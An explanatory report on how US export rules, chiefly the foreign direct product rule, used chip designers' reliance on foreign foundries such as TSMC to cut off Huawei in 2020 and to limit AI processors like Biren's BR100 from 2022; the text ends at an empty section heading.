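# Chip designers' dependence on foreign foundries as a lever of export control

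## Fabless chip companies, foundries and the reach of US export law

A fabless company designs and sells computer chips but doesn't own a chip factory. It pays a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Qualcomm work this way. So do most Chinese designers of advanced chips, including HiSilicon, the chip subsidiary of the telecoms company Huawei. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which opened in 1987 to make only chips designed by other companies. A plant for the newest chips costs well over ten billion dollars, and a foundry can spread that cost over hundreds of customers.

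The arrangement leaves the designer dependent on another company's factory, usually in another country. Since 2020 the US government has used that dependence to stop foreign foundries from making certain chips for Chinese companies, first Huawei's phone and network processors and later AI processors. Neither the foundries nor these customers are American, but the US can restrict their trade because the foundries use American software and machinery, and US export law now treats some foreign-made chips much like US goods.

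### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designed Blackwell, the AI processor it announced in 2024, in the usual way. Its engineers, many of them in California, wrote code describing what the circuit had to do. The chip has 208 billion transistors, too many to place by hand, so electronic design automation (EDA) software converted the code into logic gates, arranged the gates on the silicon, drew the wiring between them and checked the result for errors. Three companies sell most of this software: Synopsys and Cadence in California, and the German-owned Siemens EDA in Oregon. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, such as processor cores from Arm in Britain.

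The software cannot arrange anything without data about the factory, so the foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a confidential set of files about one of its process nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometers; smaller numbers are newer. The kit specifies how thin wires may be and how close together they may run, and it contains electrical models of the transistors the factory can build. It comes with libraries of small standard circuits. The kit for Blackwell came from TSMC in Taiwan and described a variant of its 4 nm technology.

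Tape-out is the release of the final layout to the foundry. The name comes from the reels of magnetic tape that once carried the file. A mask maker, often the foundry itself, uses the layout to produce dozens of masks, which are patterned plates that act as stencils for light. An error found after this point can require new masks and delay the chip by months.

TSMC then begins wafer production, building up the circuit layer by layer on round silicon wafers 30 centimeters across. This takes many hundreds of steps over roughly three months or longer. Machines deposit a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and measure what remains. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the printing machines for the newest nodes. Much of the other equipment comes from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all in California, and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. TSMC does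 most of its advanced production in Taiwan and some of it in Arizona.

A saw cuts the finished wafer into many dies, the individual pieces of patterned silicon. Blackwell uses two large dies side by side. Packaging places the dies on a base next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make that memory. TSMC does much of the packaging for Nvidia's AI processors. For simpler chips, a designer usually hires a separate company to package and test them, such as ASE in Taiwan, JCET in China or Amkor, an American company with most of its plants in Asia. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia described its supply chain as mainly concentrated in Asia, with expansion under way in the United States and Latin America.

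A Chinese fabless company goes through the same steps and, before the US restrictions, bought from largely the same suppliers. Its foundry receives the full layout of the chip, but most of what it knows about where the chips will end up comes from the customer.

### Why designers rarely change foundry

A designer who moves a chip to another foundry can reuse the code that describes the circuit's behavior, but must arrange and wire the chip again, because engineers produced the original layout with the first foundry's design kit, for its transistors and spacing rules. The designer must also license new versions of the bought-in circuit blocks, repeat the checks, pay for new masks and wait for test chips. At an advanced node the masks alone cost millions of dollars, and the whole job commonly takes a year or more. Companies seldom publish what such a move costs.

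Tesla planned for this problem by choosing both TSMC and Samsung to make its AI5 processor well before the design was final. On November 4, 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that each foundry would make a slightly different version because "they translate designs to physical form differently". Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made* quotes the post, which says Tesla aimed for its software to work identically on both versions. By April 2026 the chip had reached tape-out, with production due to be split between Samsung's plant in Texas and TSMC's in Arizona, according to TrendForce's *Musk Confirms AI5 Tape-Out, but Wrong TSMC Tag Triggers Social Media Mix-Up*. But a designer whose foundry stops taking orders at short notice usually has only a layout made for that foundry.

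Chip designers also have few other foundries to turn to. The market research firm TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at about twelve times Samsung's.

| Foundry | Home | Revenue, Q2 2026 (US$ billion) | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 40.2 | 72.5% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 3.26 | 5.9% |
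| SMIC | China | 3.0 | 5.4% |
| UMC | Taiwan | 2.18 | 3.9% |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 1.79 | 3.2% |

A separate estimate, in Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*, gives TSMC 73% of what the firm terms the pure-foundry market.

Both estimates cover all foundry work, including cheap chips for televisions and cars, so they understate how concentrated production is at the leading nodes. GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7 nm in 2018, and UMC stopped at 14 nm. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remain at the newest nodes. SMIC makes 7 nm chips in China but is itself under US restrictions. Even a designer with a second layout ready would need production capacity, and TrendForce found that demand for AI server processors had kept TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines full.

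A designer that moved from TSMC to Samsung or Intel would still depend on American suppliers, because the same few toolmakers equip all three. In 2020 the law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted that many non-US foundries rely heavily on US technology and software, and would find it hard to separate the American part of a production line from the rest.

### Export licenses and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules determine which goods, software and technology need an export license, depending on the recipient and the use. A license is BIS's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated purpose.

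Most exports need no license. Whether an export needs one depends on the item's classification, destination, end user and end use, and on conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project, according to the 2019 text of the regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 736.2*. To classify an item, the exporter looks for its entry on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control. Items controlled for "national security" require a license for many destinations, including China, while those controlled only for "anti-terrorism" require one for just a few, such as Iran.

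These rules apply only to items "subject to the EAR", the regulation's phrase for being within US jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the chapter on scope, covers everything inside the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world. An American etching machine in a Taiwanese factory is still subject to the EAR. The chips it processes there are foreign-made items, and separate tests apply to them.

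The Entity List is a BIS list of foreign companies, institutions and people. Suppliers may need a license to send a listed company even ordinary items that they could otherwise ship freely. BIS added Huawei in May 2019, and according to Cleary Gottlieb, neither US nor non-US companies could then send it items subject to the EAR without a license. BIS generally refused these licenses under a presumption of denial. Suppliers also cannot escape the rules by not asking questions, because the regulations' definition of "knowledge", set out in Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020), includes awareness of a high probability, which regulators may infer from willful avoidance of the facts.

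Which affiliates a company's listing should cover has also been in dispute. In 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to foreign affiliates at least 50% owned by listed parties, then suspended the change from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*, the suspension notice provided for the change to take effect again on November 10, 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

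Listing a company restricts trade with it only in items subject to the EAR, so a foreign supplier, such as a foundry in Taiwan, could go on selling it anything else. Akin Gump wrote that for several decades, a foreign-made item outside the United States could come under the EAR either through its American content or through the American technology or software used to produce it.

### The share of US content

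The content route is the de minimis test, which applies US rules to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few heavily restricted countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, as modified in 2015, set the threshold at zero for certain military and satellite parts in products going to countries under a US arms embargo.

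The calculation itself is a simple fraction:

US share = (value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made product) × 100

Both values are fair market prices. The test is lenient mostly because of how the Bureau of Industry and Security defines "controlled content" in its guidance on the calculation. An American part counts only if shipping it by itself to the product's destination would require a license, and the exporter must ignore the Entity List when deciding this. A part that could be shipped to an ordinary buyer in China without a license therefore counts as zero, even when the actual buyer is on the list.

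The part must also be "incorporated" in the product, meaning that the product needs it to function, sellers customarily include it, and it travels with the product. Technology and source code used in design or production do not qualify. This exclusion is decisive for chips because the American contribution lies mostly in the design software and the factory equipment, neither of which becomes part of the chip.

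### The foreign direct product rule before 2020

The second route, the foreign direct product rule, does deal with production. A "direct product" is the immediate result of using technology or software. "Technology" here means know-how, such as blueprints and process instructions, so a machine built from American blueprints is a direct product of US technology.

Before May 2020 the rule applied to a foreign-made item only when all of these conditions held, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibition No. 3* lays them out:

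- The US technology or software behind the item was of a kind that required a written assurance, a foreign recipient's promise not to pass it or its products on to certain countries. In general this meant technology or software under national security control.
- The foreign-made item was itself under national security control.
- The item was going to a country in one of several listed groups, which included China.

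The rule also covered a factory's output if the plant, or a major component of it, was the direct product of US technology that required the same written assurance. The conditions on the item and its destination were the same. BIS now defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including test equipment, so a single machine can qualify.

The pre-2020 rule addressed the risk that a foreign company would use sensitive American know-how to make an equally sensitive product and ship it to a rival state, but it was a poor fit for ordinary chips made in a foundry full of American tools. The old conditions still apply alongside newer, broader ones. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved them from the regulation's list of general prohibitions to its chapter on scope, a change that the bureau's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) presented mainly as consolidation and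 clarification.

### A chip outside both tests

Suppose a Chinese fabless company on the Entity List designs a phone processor in early 2020 and a foundry in Taiwan makes it. The finished chip has a market price of $100. The amounts below are invented, but each is treated as the rules require.

| American contribution | Value per chip | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Part in the package that would need a license for China | $4 | $4 |
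| Part in the package that would not | $6 | $0 |
| Design software | $10 | $0 |
| Use of American machines at the foundry | $20 | $0 |

American companies contributed $40 of the chip's value, but only $4 of that counts toward the threshold, so the US share is 4%. The controlled parts would have to be worth more than $25 for the chip to come under US rules. The American maker of the $6 part could not sell it directly to the listed company without a license, yet the foundry could ship the same part to that company inside the chip.

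The foundry must also check the chip against the foreign direct product rule. Much commercial design software was under anti-terrorism control only, so it required no written assurance and did not trigger the rule. If one essential etching machine was built from US technology under national security control, the factory would meet its condition, and China is on the rule's list of destinations. But the rule applies only if every condition holds, and an ordinary phone processor is not under national security control. The chip is therefore not subject to the EAR, and the foundry can send it to the listed company without a license.

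Some other chips made on the same machine would have required a license to send to the same customer. Certain radiation-hardened circuits, for example, are controlled for national security reasons.

Foreign suppliers used this gap to keep selling to Huawei after its listing. According to Cleary Gottlieb, they could do so because their products contained too little controlled US content, or because the American technology behind them was not the kind that triggered the rule. On May 15, 2020, Keith Krach, an under secretary at the State Department, called Huawei's use of American design software and manufacturing equipment a "loophole" in a statement that Akin Gump reproduced. The same day, BIS changed the direct product rule for Huawei and its listed affiliates.

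## Huawei's HiSilicon loses TSMC, 2019–2020

HiSilicon designed the Kirin processors in Huawei's more expensive phones and many of the chips in its mobile base stations, and it relied on TSMC to make the most advanced of them. TSMC kept making them for a year after BIS put Huawei and HiSilicon on the Entity List. It stopped taking orders only when BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule for Huawei on May 15, 2020. The May rule covered chips that Huawei had designed, and a second rule on August 17 extended the restriction to nearly any chip Huawei might buy.

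### Why the 2019 listing left TSMC free

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates, including HiSilicon, to the Entity List on May 16, 2019. According to White & Case's *US Designates Huawei to Entity List, Issues Temporary General License* (2019), none of the usual license exceptions applied to shipments to these companies, but the restrictions did not cover unlisted affiliates that were separately incorporated. BIS added 46 more affiliates that August and another 38 a year later, saying that Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the controls.

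A week after the listing, TSMC told reporters at its technology symposium in Hsinchu that it expected no major change in its shipments to Huawei. Google and Arm had just cut ties with Huawei. Spokesperson Elizabeth Sun said TSMC's products contained less than 25% US-origin software and technology. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that this figure came from an internal assessment and an outside lawyer in the United States.

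Sun was describing the de minimis threshold more loosely than the regulation does. Business Standard's *TSMC to continue making chips for Huawei*, which relays a Nikkei Asian Review report, states TSMC's position more precisely: American intellectual property and materials could count toward the 25%, but chipmaking equipment did not.

The old foreign direct product rule did not cover Kirin chips either, because phone processors are not controlled for national security reasons. Those controls cover a relatively small set of sensitive products, according to *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

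The listing stopped most American goods from reaching Huawei, as the law firm Skadden (2020) noted, but many of Huawei's suppliers used factories and subcontractors around the world. The listing also gave Huawei a new reason to prefer its own designs, because TSMC could sell it a Kirin chip when an American company could not sell it a comparable chip made in an American factory. In a statement reprinted by Converge Digest, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross later called this an "indigenization effort" and pointed out that it still depended on US technology.

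TSMC's accounts are consistent with a shift toward HiSilicon. TSMC's *Form 20-F* for 2020, its annual report to the US securities regulator, shows that the company's second-largest customer accounted for less than 10% of revenue in 2018 and 14% in 2019. The filing does not name customers, but Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) identifies Huawei as the second-largest.

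### The rule of May 15, 2020

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* presented the new rule as a narrow measure against Huawei's purchases of chips that depended on American software and technology. BIS left the old direct product rule in place and wrote a separate one into a footnote to the Entity List. It put a superscript 1 beside every entry for Huawei and its affiliates, which is where the term "footnote 1 entity" comes from. Listed companies without the mark faced only the ordinary restrictions, but BIS could apply the new rule to another company by adding the mark to its entry.

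The full text of the new rule, in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), dropped two conditions that had kept phone chips outside the old one. The finished item no longer had to be under national security control, and its country of destination no longer mattered. A supplier needed a license if the item had the required connection to American software or technology and the supplier knew it was going to a footnote 1 entity anywhere in the world.

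BIS defined that connection with 16 classification codes covering software and technology for electronics, computers and telecommunications. Half of the codes cover items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, so ordinary commercial design software could now trigger the rule.

The rule had two branches, one for designs and one for factories.

The design branch covered anything Huawei had produced or developed that was the direct product of software or technology under one of the 16 codes. BIS gave the example of an integrated circuit that a Huawei company designs with electronic design automation software. The design becomes subject to the EAR if the software is, and even foreign software can be subject to the EAR through its American content or origins. A Huawei affiliate in Europe would then need a license to send the design file to HiSilicon in Shenzhen.

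The factory branch had more effect on TSMC. It covered a foreign-made item that met both of these conditions:

- The plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, was the direct product of US-origin technology or software under one of the 16 codes.
- The item was a direct product of software or technology that Huawei had produced or developed. For a chip, this meant that a foundry had made it to Huawei's design.

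A single essential machine could count as a major component. When a company later asked BIS to define "essential", the agency replied that equipment under the relevant codes was essential if it was used in any stage of production, from engineering to inspection and quality assurance. A machine made outside the United States could also count if its maker had built it from the specified American technology.

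HiSilicon could not avoid the rule by changing its design software. BIS wrote that the factory branch applied to a chip of Huawei's design "whether or not such design is subject to the EAR". Even if HiSilicon's engineers had designed the entire chip with Chinese software, TSMC would still have needed a license to deliver it because of the machines in TSMC's factory.

The rule took effect on the day BIS announced it, but foundries had a grace period. They could deliver chips to Huawei without a license if they had started production before May 15 and shipped the chips by September 14. Commerce said it wanted to avoid immediate economic harm to foreign foundries that had already begun work. Since an advanced wafer takes three months or longer to produce, four months was enough to finish most of the wafers already on the line and to package some of them. Items under the design branch got no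 such period unless they were already in transit or waiting to be loaded.

### Chips that another company had designed

Both branches applied only if Huawei had a part in the design, so neither covered a finished processor that Huawei bought from another designer. MediaTek, a fabless company in Taiwan, sells phone processors to many handset makers and has TSMC manufacture them. In June 2020 MediaTek could still sell Huawei a 5G processor without a US license, even if TSMC had made it on the same machines as a Kirin. Huawei would lose some of the advantages of a chip designed around its own phones, but it could keep selling phones.

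American suppliers objected to this. One company wrote to BIS that if the aim was to stop Huawei from designing its own chips, the government should let US companies sell Huawei ordinary chips instead, at least where foreign equivalents were easy to get. BIS accepted that American and foreign suppliers faced unequal treatment, but it responded by restricting the foreign suppliers too.

It was also somewhat unclear what counted as a Huawei design. Companies told BIS that several parties often contribute to one chip, and suggested that the rule exclude products that Huawei had not wholly or mainly developed, or for which it had only supplied specifications. Such an exclusion would have given Huawei a reason to hand part of the work to a partner. BIS was also concerned about designs that drew on the design rules in a foundry's kit. It wrote that Huawei was trying to use those rules to support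 chips that had previously been outside US jurisdiction.

### The rule of August 17, 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) resolved these problems by deleting the words about Huawei's design from both branches. The factory branch now covered a chip made in a plant with the relevant American equipment "no matter from whose design". The list of 16 codes stayed the same.

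To keep the rule from applying to every chip in the world, BIS tied it more closely to Huawei's part in the sale or in the finished product. A supplier needed a license if it knew that a footnote 1 entity was a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser, intermediate recipient or end user. It also needed one if it knew that the item would go into, or help to make or develop, any part, component or equipment that such an entity produced, bought or ordered. Orrick's *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020) linked the change to Huawei's ability to buy chips from non-US companies in place of its own.

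The wording also covered indirect deliveries. A foundry making chips for a Huawei product needed a license even if it sent the wafers to an independent packaging company or the finished chips to a contractor that assembled phones. BIS added a note that a wafer counted as a foreign-made item whether or not it was finished. But the requirement applied only if the foundry knew, or had good reason to suspect, that Huawei was involved. This condition became important later, when TSMC-made dies reached Huawei through another customer.

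BIS kept the presumption of denial for most items but would consider applications case by case for items that could support telecommunications equipment and devices only below the 5G level, such as 4G phones. As written, this exception applied to HiSilicon's own 4G designs as well as to those of its rivals.

Other chip designers got much less time than TSMC got in May. They had until September 14, the deadline that already applied to HiSilicon's orders, to deliver chips that were in production before August 17. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* said that the change restricted foreign-made chips "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips".

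### The Kirin 9000 under each version of the law

Huawei introduced the Kirin 9000 in October 2020, in its Mate 40 phones. HiSilicon designed the chip, which had a built-in 5G modem, and TSMC made it on its 5 nm process, then the newest in the industry.

Before May 15, 2020, TSMC could deliver the chip without a license because neither the de minimis test nor the old direct product rule made it subject to the EAR.

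From May 15, TSMC needed a license to ship a chip if essential equipment in its factory came from American technology under the listed codes, a footnote 1 entity had designed the chip, and TSMC knew the chip was going to Huawei. The Kirin met all three conditions, and BIS would presumably refuse the license. Wafers that TSMC had started before May 15 were exempt if they shipped by September 14.

From August 17, TSMC no longer needed to consider who had designed the chip. This changed the result for a MediaTek processor from the same factory, but not for the Kirin.

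| Chip that TSMC makes for a Huawei phone | Before May 15, 2020 | From May 15 | From August 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000, 5G | No license | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| MediaTek 5G processor | No license | No license | License, presumption of denial |
| MediaTek 4G processor | No license | No license | License, case-by-case review |

The table leaves out the grace periods. It also assumes that the supplier knows the chip is for Huawei, and TSMC could hardly deny knowing this about a chip it made for HiSilicon.

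### Why TSMC complied

TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and started no new production for it after May 15, 2020. In its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) on July 16, TSMC told analysts that it did not plan to ship wafers to Huawei after September 14. The public comment period on the May rule had closed on July 14, and TSMC acknowledged that BIS had not yet made its final decision.

TSMC is a Taiwanese company, but it had strong reasons to obey American export rules. Its factories needed American machines, which in turn needed spare parts and service. BIS can bar a company that breaks its rules from receiving any American goods. It did this in April 2018 to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Within weeks, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. In the risk section of its 2020 filing, TSMC wrote that it depended on a limited number of equipment makers, that delivery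 could take six months or more, and that export controls could make key equipment unavailable.

On the July call, an analyst from the brokerage CLSA asked whether TSMC could build an advanced production line without American equipment, intellectual property or materials within five or ten years, or even longer. TSMC replied that this would be "extremely difficult" and that it was not working on it. Its business depended on introducing a better process about every two years, so it wanted the best tools available. A line without American tools might have made older chips for Huawei, but by TSMC's account it would not have been practical for a chip like the Kirin 9000.

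TSMC would also have put far more revenue at risk by defying the rule than by dropping Huawei. It reported that "Customer B", apparently Huawei, brought in about NT$153 billion in 2019, roughly US$5 billion, or 14% of revenue. In 2020, according to TSMC, customers headquartered in North America accounted for 62% of revenue, and the largest single customer for 25%. TSMC made those customers' chips, like Huawei's, on production lines that used American equipment.

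TSMC also found other buyers for the capacity. In July 2020 it forecast that its revenue for the year would grow by more than 20% in US dollar terms despite losing Huawei, because of strong demand for 5G phones and high-performance computing. It raised its investment budget for the year to between $16 billion and $17 billion. The results were better than forecast. Revenue in Taiwanese dollars rose by 25%, and wafer shipments rose from 81% of capacity in 2019 to 94% in 2020. TSMC wrote that the expanded US controls had not materially affected its results. The pandemic had raised demand for electronics just as Huawei's orders ended, so complying with the controls hurt TSMC much less than it might have in a weaker market.

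On the day of the May rule, TSMC announced plans for a 5 nm factory in Arizona, with support from the US and state governments. The timing led to speculation about a bargain over Huawei, but TSMC presented the plant as a way to serve customers and recruit staff. In public, the company said only that it would follow the law when it discussed the rule.

### Huawei's stockpile and its phone business

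TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei on September 15, 2020. By then Huawei had spent months building up a reserve of chips. An analyst on the July call expected TSMC to ship wafers to Huawei at "elevated levels" in the third quarter, and another said that many Chinese companies were stockpiling chips because they feared sanctions. TSMC did not disclose how many chips it delivered to Huawei before the September cutoff.

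In TSMC's customer figures, Customer B's purchases rose from NT$153 billion in 2019 to NT$167 billion in 2020. If Customer B was Huawei in both years, TSMC earned more from Huawei in eight and a half months of 2020 than in all of 2019, and its monthly revenue from Huawei was about 55% higher. Some of that increase probably came from the higher price of 5 nm wafers and some from Huawei's ordinary growth, rather than from the rush.

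Huawei knew the reserve would run out. Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, said in August 2020 that the Kirin 9000 would probably be the last generation of its high-end chips, since production had to end by September 15. He added that Huawei had designed chips for more than a decade but had not invested in manufacturing them.

The market research firm IDC estimated that Huawei shipped about 241 million phones in 2019, or 17.6% of the world market. This was more than in 2018, despite the Entity List designation and the loss of Google's apps on new models. In the second quarter of 2020 Huawei briefly became the world's largest phone maker, with 20% of the market. By the fourth quarter its share had fallen to 8.4% and its shipments to 32 million, about 42% fewer than a year earlier. It shipped 189 million phones in all of 2020. The research firm Omdia estimated that it shipped only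 35 million in 2021.

Part of that last drop came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. The buyers were a group of more than 30 Honor agents and dealers, along with other investors. Huawei said that its phone business was under "tremendous pressure" because it could not get the components it needed, and that it would keep no shares in Honor. Honor was shipping more than 70 million phones a year. Even without those phones in the 2020 total, Huawei's phone shipments fell by roughly 70% in 2021.

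As a separate company, Honor was not on the Entity List, and in January 2021 it announced supply agreements with Qualcomm, MediaTek and others. It resumed making 5G phones with the kind of processors that Huawei could not buy. By selling Honor, Huawei gave up ownership of a large business but saved it and its dealers from the chip shortage.

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, to 637 billion yuan. Revenue from its consumer business fell by half, while revenue from telecoms operators fell by only 7%. Base stations sell in much smaller numbers than phones, so a given stock of chips lasts longer, and Huawei could save its reserves for that business. Counterpoint Research estimated that HiSilicon's share of the market for phone processors had fallen to zero by the third quarter of 2022. Its share recovered only after SMIC began to make new Kirin chips in China.

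BIS approved some applications from other suppliers. Intel said in September 2020 that it had a license to supply Huawei with certain products, and Qualcomm confirmed in November that it had one covering some 4G chips. BIS approved 113 licenses for Huawei's suppliers, worth about $61 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in October 2021. A license's value is a ceiling on sales, and companies often sell much less, so the total is a poor measure of how many chips reached Huawei.

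With these licenses, BIS softened the rule by letting Huawei stay in the phone market with American processors, but it denied Huawei 5G, which competitors were using to sell new models. The P50 phones that Huawei launched in July 2021 were all 4G. Some models ran on leftover Kirin 9000 chips and others on a version of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888 without 5G.

### Objections to the rules

Many companies and governments objected to the rules' reach, because BIS would require an American license for a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, even if the chip never entered the United States. BIS based its authority on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on the view that a country may set conditions on the use of its technology abroad. The act exempted the rules from the usual requirement to seek public comment first. BIS invited comment on the May rule after it had taken effect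 and received eleven comments.

Several comments dealt with the burden on suppliers. One commenter asked how a company could possibly look that deeply into the supply and design chains of its customers and suppliers. BIS answered that the existing definition of knowledge and its know-your-customer guidance set out how much checking was necessary. Another request was for a six-month grace period, to match a more realistic production cycle. BIS refused, saying that it had consulted many producers about the deadline and that no others had asked for more time.

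An industry association wanted BIS to exempt older technology, such as radio and signal-conversion chips on 28, 65 and 130 nm processes, which it considered much less important for security. BIS had rejected a technical cutoff before the May rule because it wanted to review all transactions with Huawei. In August it began to distinguish 5G from older network technology in license decisions, but even a simple chip for an old network needed a license if it met the other conditions.

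The comments did more to widen the rule than to narrow it. Companies had complained that they could not always tell who had designed a chip, so BIS made the rule apply regardless of the designer. This made the rule easier to apply but hurt Huawei and its remaining suppliers.

In response, China published rules in September 2020 for a list of "unreliable" foreign entities, which could face limits on trade and investment in China. In January 2021 it also adopted what TSMC described as a blocking statute, which lets Chinese companies seek compensation for losses they suffer because a multinational obeyed certain foreign laws. A foundry that refused to supply Huawei to avoid US penalties could therefore, in principle, be sued in China. TSMC listed this among its risks in its 2020 filing, but reported no material effect so far and did not resume shipments.

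Equipment makers worried more about their future sales. SEMI, their trade association, warned in 2020 that the restrictions would make American technology look unreliable and encourage foreign customers to remove it from their factories. Foundries did have a reason to do so, because under the factory branch even a foundry with no American parts in its chips needed permission to serve Huawei. It could avoid this requirement only by removing every relevant tool. It also had to consider that BIS might add the footnote 1 mark to another of its customers.

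Leading-edge foundries had little ability to act on the incentive to replace American tools. One remaining American inspection machine could be enough to keep a production line under the rule, so replacing most of the tools would bring no legal benefit. TSMC told investors that it was still working with its existing equipment partners, and it increased its spending on new capacity while winding down Huawei's orders. Chinese foundries had more reason to accept worse or slower machines, because they could not count on buying American ones.

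## Biren and the performance limits of October 2022

The Huawei rules applied to one named customer. TSMC could still make equally powerful chips for Chinese companies without the footnote 1 designation, and by 2022 several Chinese start-ups relied on it for AI processors meant to compete with Nvidia's. On October 7, 2022, BIS announced a rule that covered all of them by limiting chip performance. A foreign foundry now needed a license to send any chip above the limits to China, whoever had designed it. Less than three weeks later, TSMC had stopped production for Biren Technology, a Shanghai start-up that believed its chips were below the limits.

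### A rule about the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips, to the Commerce Control List. BIS wrote that China was using AI and supercomputers to speed up military decisions and to design weapons, including nuclear ones. Exporting 3A090 chips to China required a license, and BIS would generally review applications with a presumption of denial.

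To apply this to chips made abroad, BIS added the advanced-computing foreign direct product rule, which took effect on October 21. A foreign-made chip became subject to the EAR if it met all of these conditions:

- It was the direct product of software or technology under one of 19 codes, or it came from a plant whose essential equipment was. These were the 16 codes in the Huawei rule and three more.
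- Its performance reached the limits in 3A090.
- The supplier knew that it was going to China, or into a computer or similar equipment going there.

TSMC used American equipment, which met the first condition, and Biren's location in Shanghai almost certainly met the third. Whether the controls applied to Biren's chips therefore depended on the performance limits.

A company headquartered in China also needed a license to send the production technology for a 3A090 chip out of the country if it had created that technology with software subject to the EAR. The technology could include the layout file that a designer sends to its foundry. BIS advised foreign recipients to consider confirming that the Chinese company had a license, because the EAR forbade anyone to continue using technology exported without one. TSMC could therefore violate the EAR by using an unlicensed layout file, even before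 it made any wafers.

Unlike the Huawei rules, the October rule gave foundries no grace period for unfinished wafers. Its transitional clause covered only goods already in transit or waiting to be loaded.

### The two limits

A chip came under 3A090 only if it reached both limits:

- **Processing performance:** trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
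- **Input-output speed:** the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out volatile memory.

Bit length is the size of the numbers a chip works with. Many AI processors can do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds comparable. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying the number of trillions by the bit length gives 4,800 in both cases. If the results differed, the highest counted.

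The second limit targeted chips that work in large groups. Developers train big AI models on thousands of processors that constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave the processors waiting. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip, scored 4,992 on processing and exactly 600 GB/s on links, just enough to reach both limits. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,285 on processing, but its connection to the computer carried only 64 GB/s, so it needed no license under 3A090.

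For both measurements, BIS assumed the highest value the manufacturer claimed "in a manual or brochure", so a start-up that had advertised its chip as a match for Nvidia's could not easily tell its foundry that the chip was slower.

### Biren's calculation

Biren was started in 2019 by founders including Zhang Wen, a former president of the face-recognition company SenseTime, and Jiao Guofang, who had worked at Qualcomm and Huawei. It raised 1.1 billion yuan (about $160 million) in its first funding round and announced its BR100 chip in August 2022. According to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*, the company said the BR100 could match Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. The chip had 77 billion transistors and was made on TSMC's 7 nm process, according to Peddie's *China’s Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions*.

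In *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis considered Biren's design the most advanced of any Chinese AI chip in production and wrote that no factory in China could yet make one like it. The BR100 joined two identical dies in one package, while the cheaper BR104 had one die.

The published figures for the BR100 give a clear result on processing:

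2,048 TOPS × 8 bits = 16,384

This is more than three times the limit. For links, the BR100 had eight connections to other Biren processors, which the company called BLinks and which carried 512 GB/s in total. A further 128 GB/s connected it to the rest of the server:

512 + 128 = 640 GB/s

The BR100 as announced was therefore above both limits. To get below the first, Biren would have had to reduce the chip from 2,048 TOPS to less than 600, giving up more than 70% of its performance. The second was much easier. Each BLink carried 64 GB/s, so removing one was enough:

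(7 × 64) + 128 = 576 GB/s

The chip would still score 16,384 on processing, more than three times the A100's score, but by this calculation TSMC could ship it to China without the license Nvidia would need for the A100.

Biren reportedly made this change. SemiAnalysis found that it had cut the number of BLinks from eight to seven and updated its website. Before the rule came out, a Biren employee had described plans to use all eight. TechNode (2022), relaying a Financial Times report, gave the same reduction from 640 to 576 GB/s and quoted a senior Biren engineer who said there were "several ways" to calculate the transfer rate.

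Designing a product just below the limit BIS had published was legal, and other designers also pursued this approach. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, was studying changes to a 5 nm AI chip, which a source told the Financial Times could take months and cost more than $10 million. Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the A100's processing performance but links of only 400 GB/s.

### One chip or two

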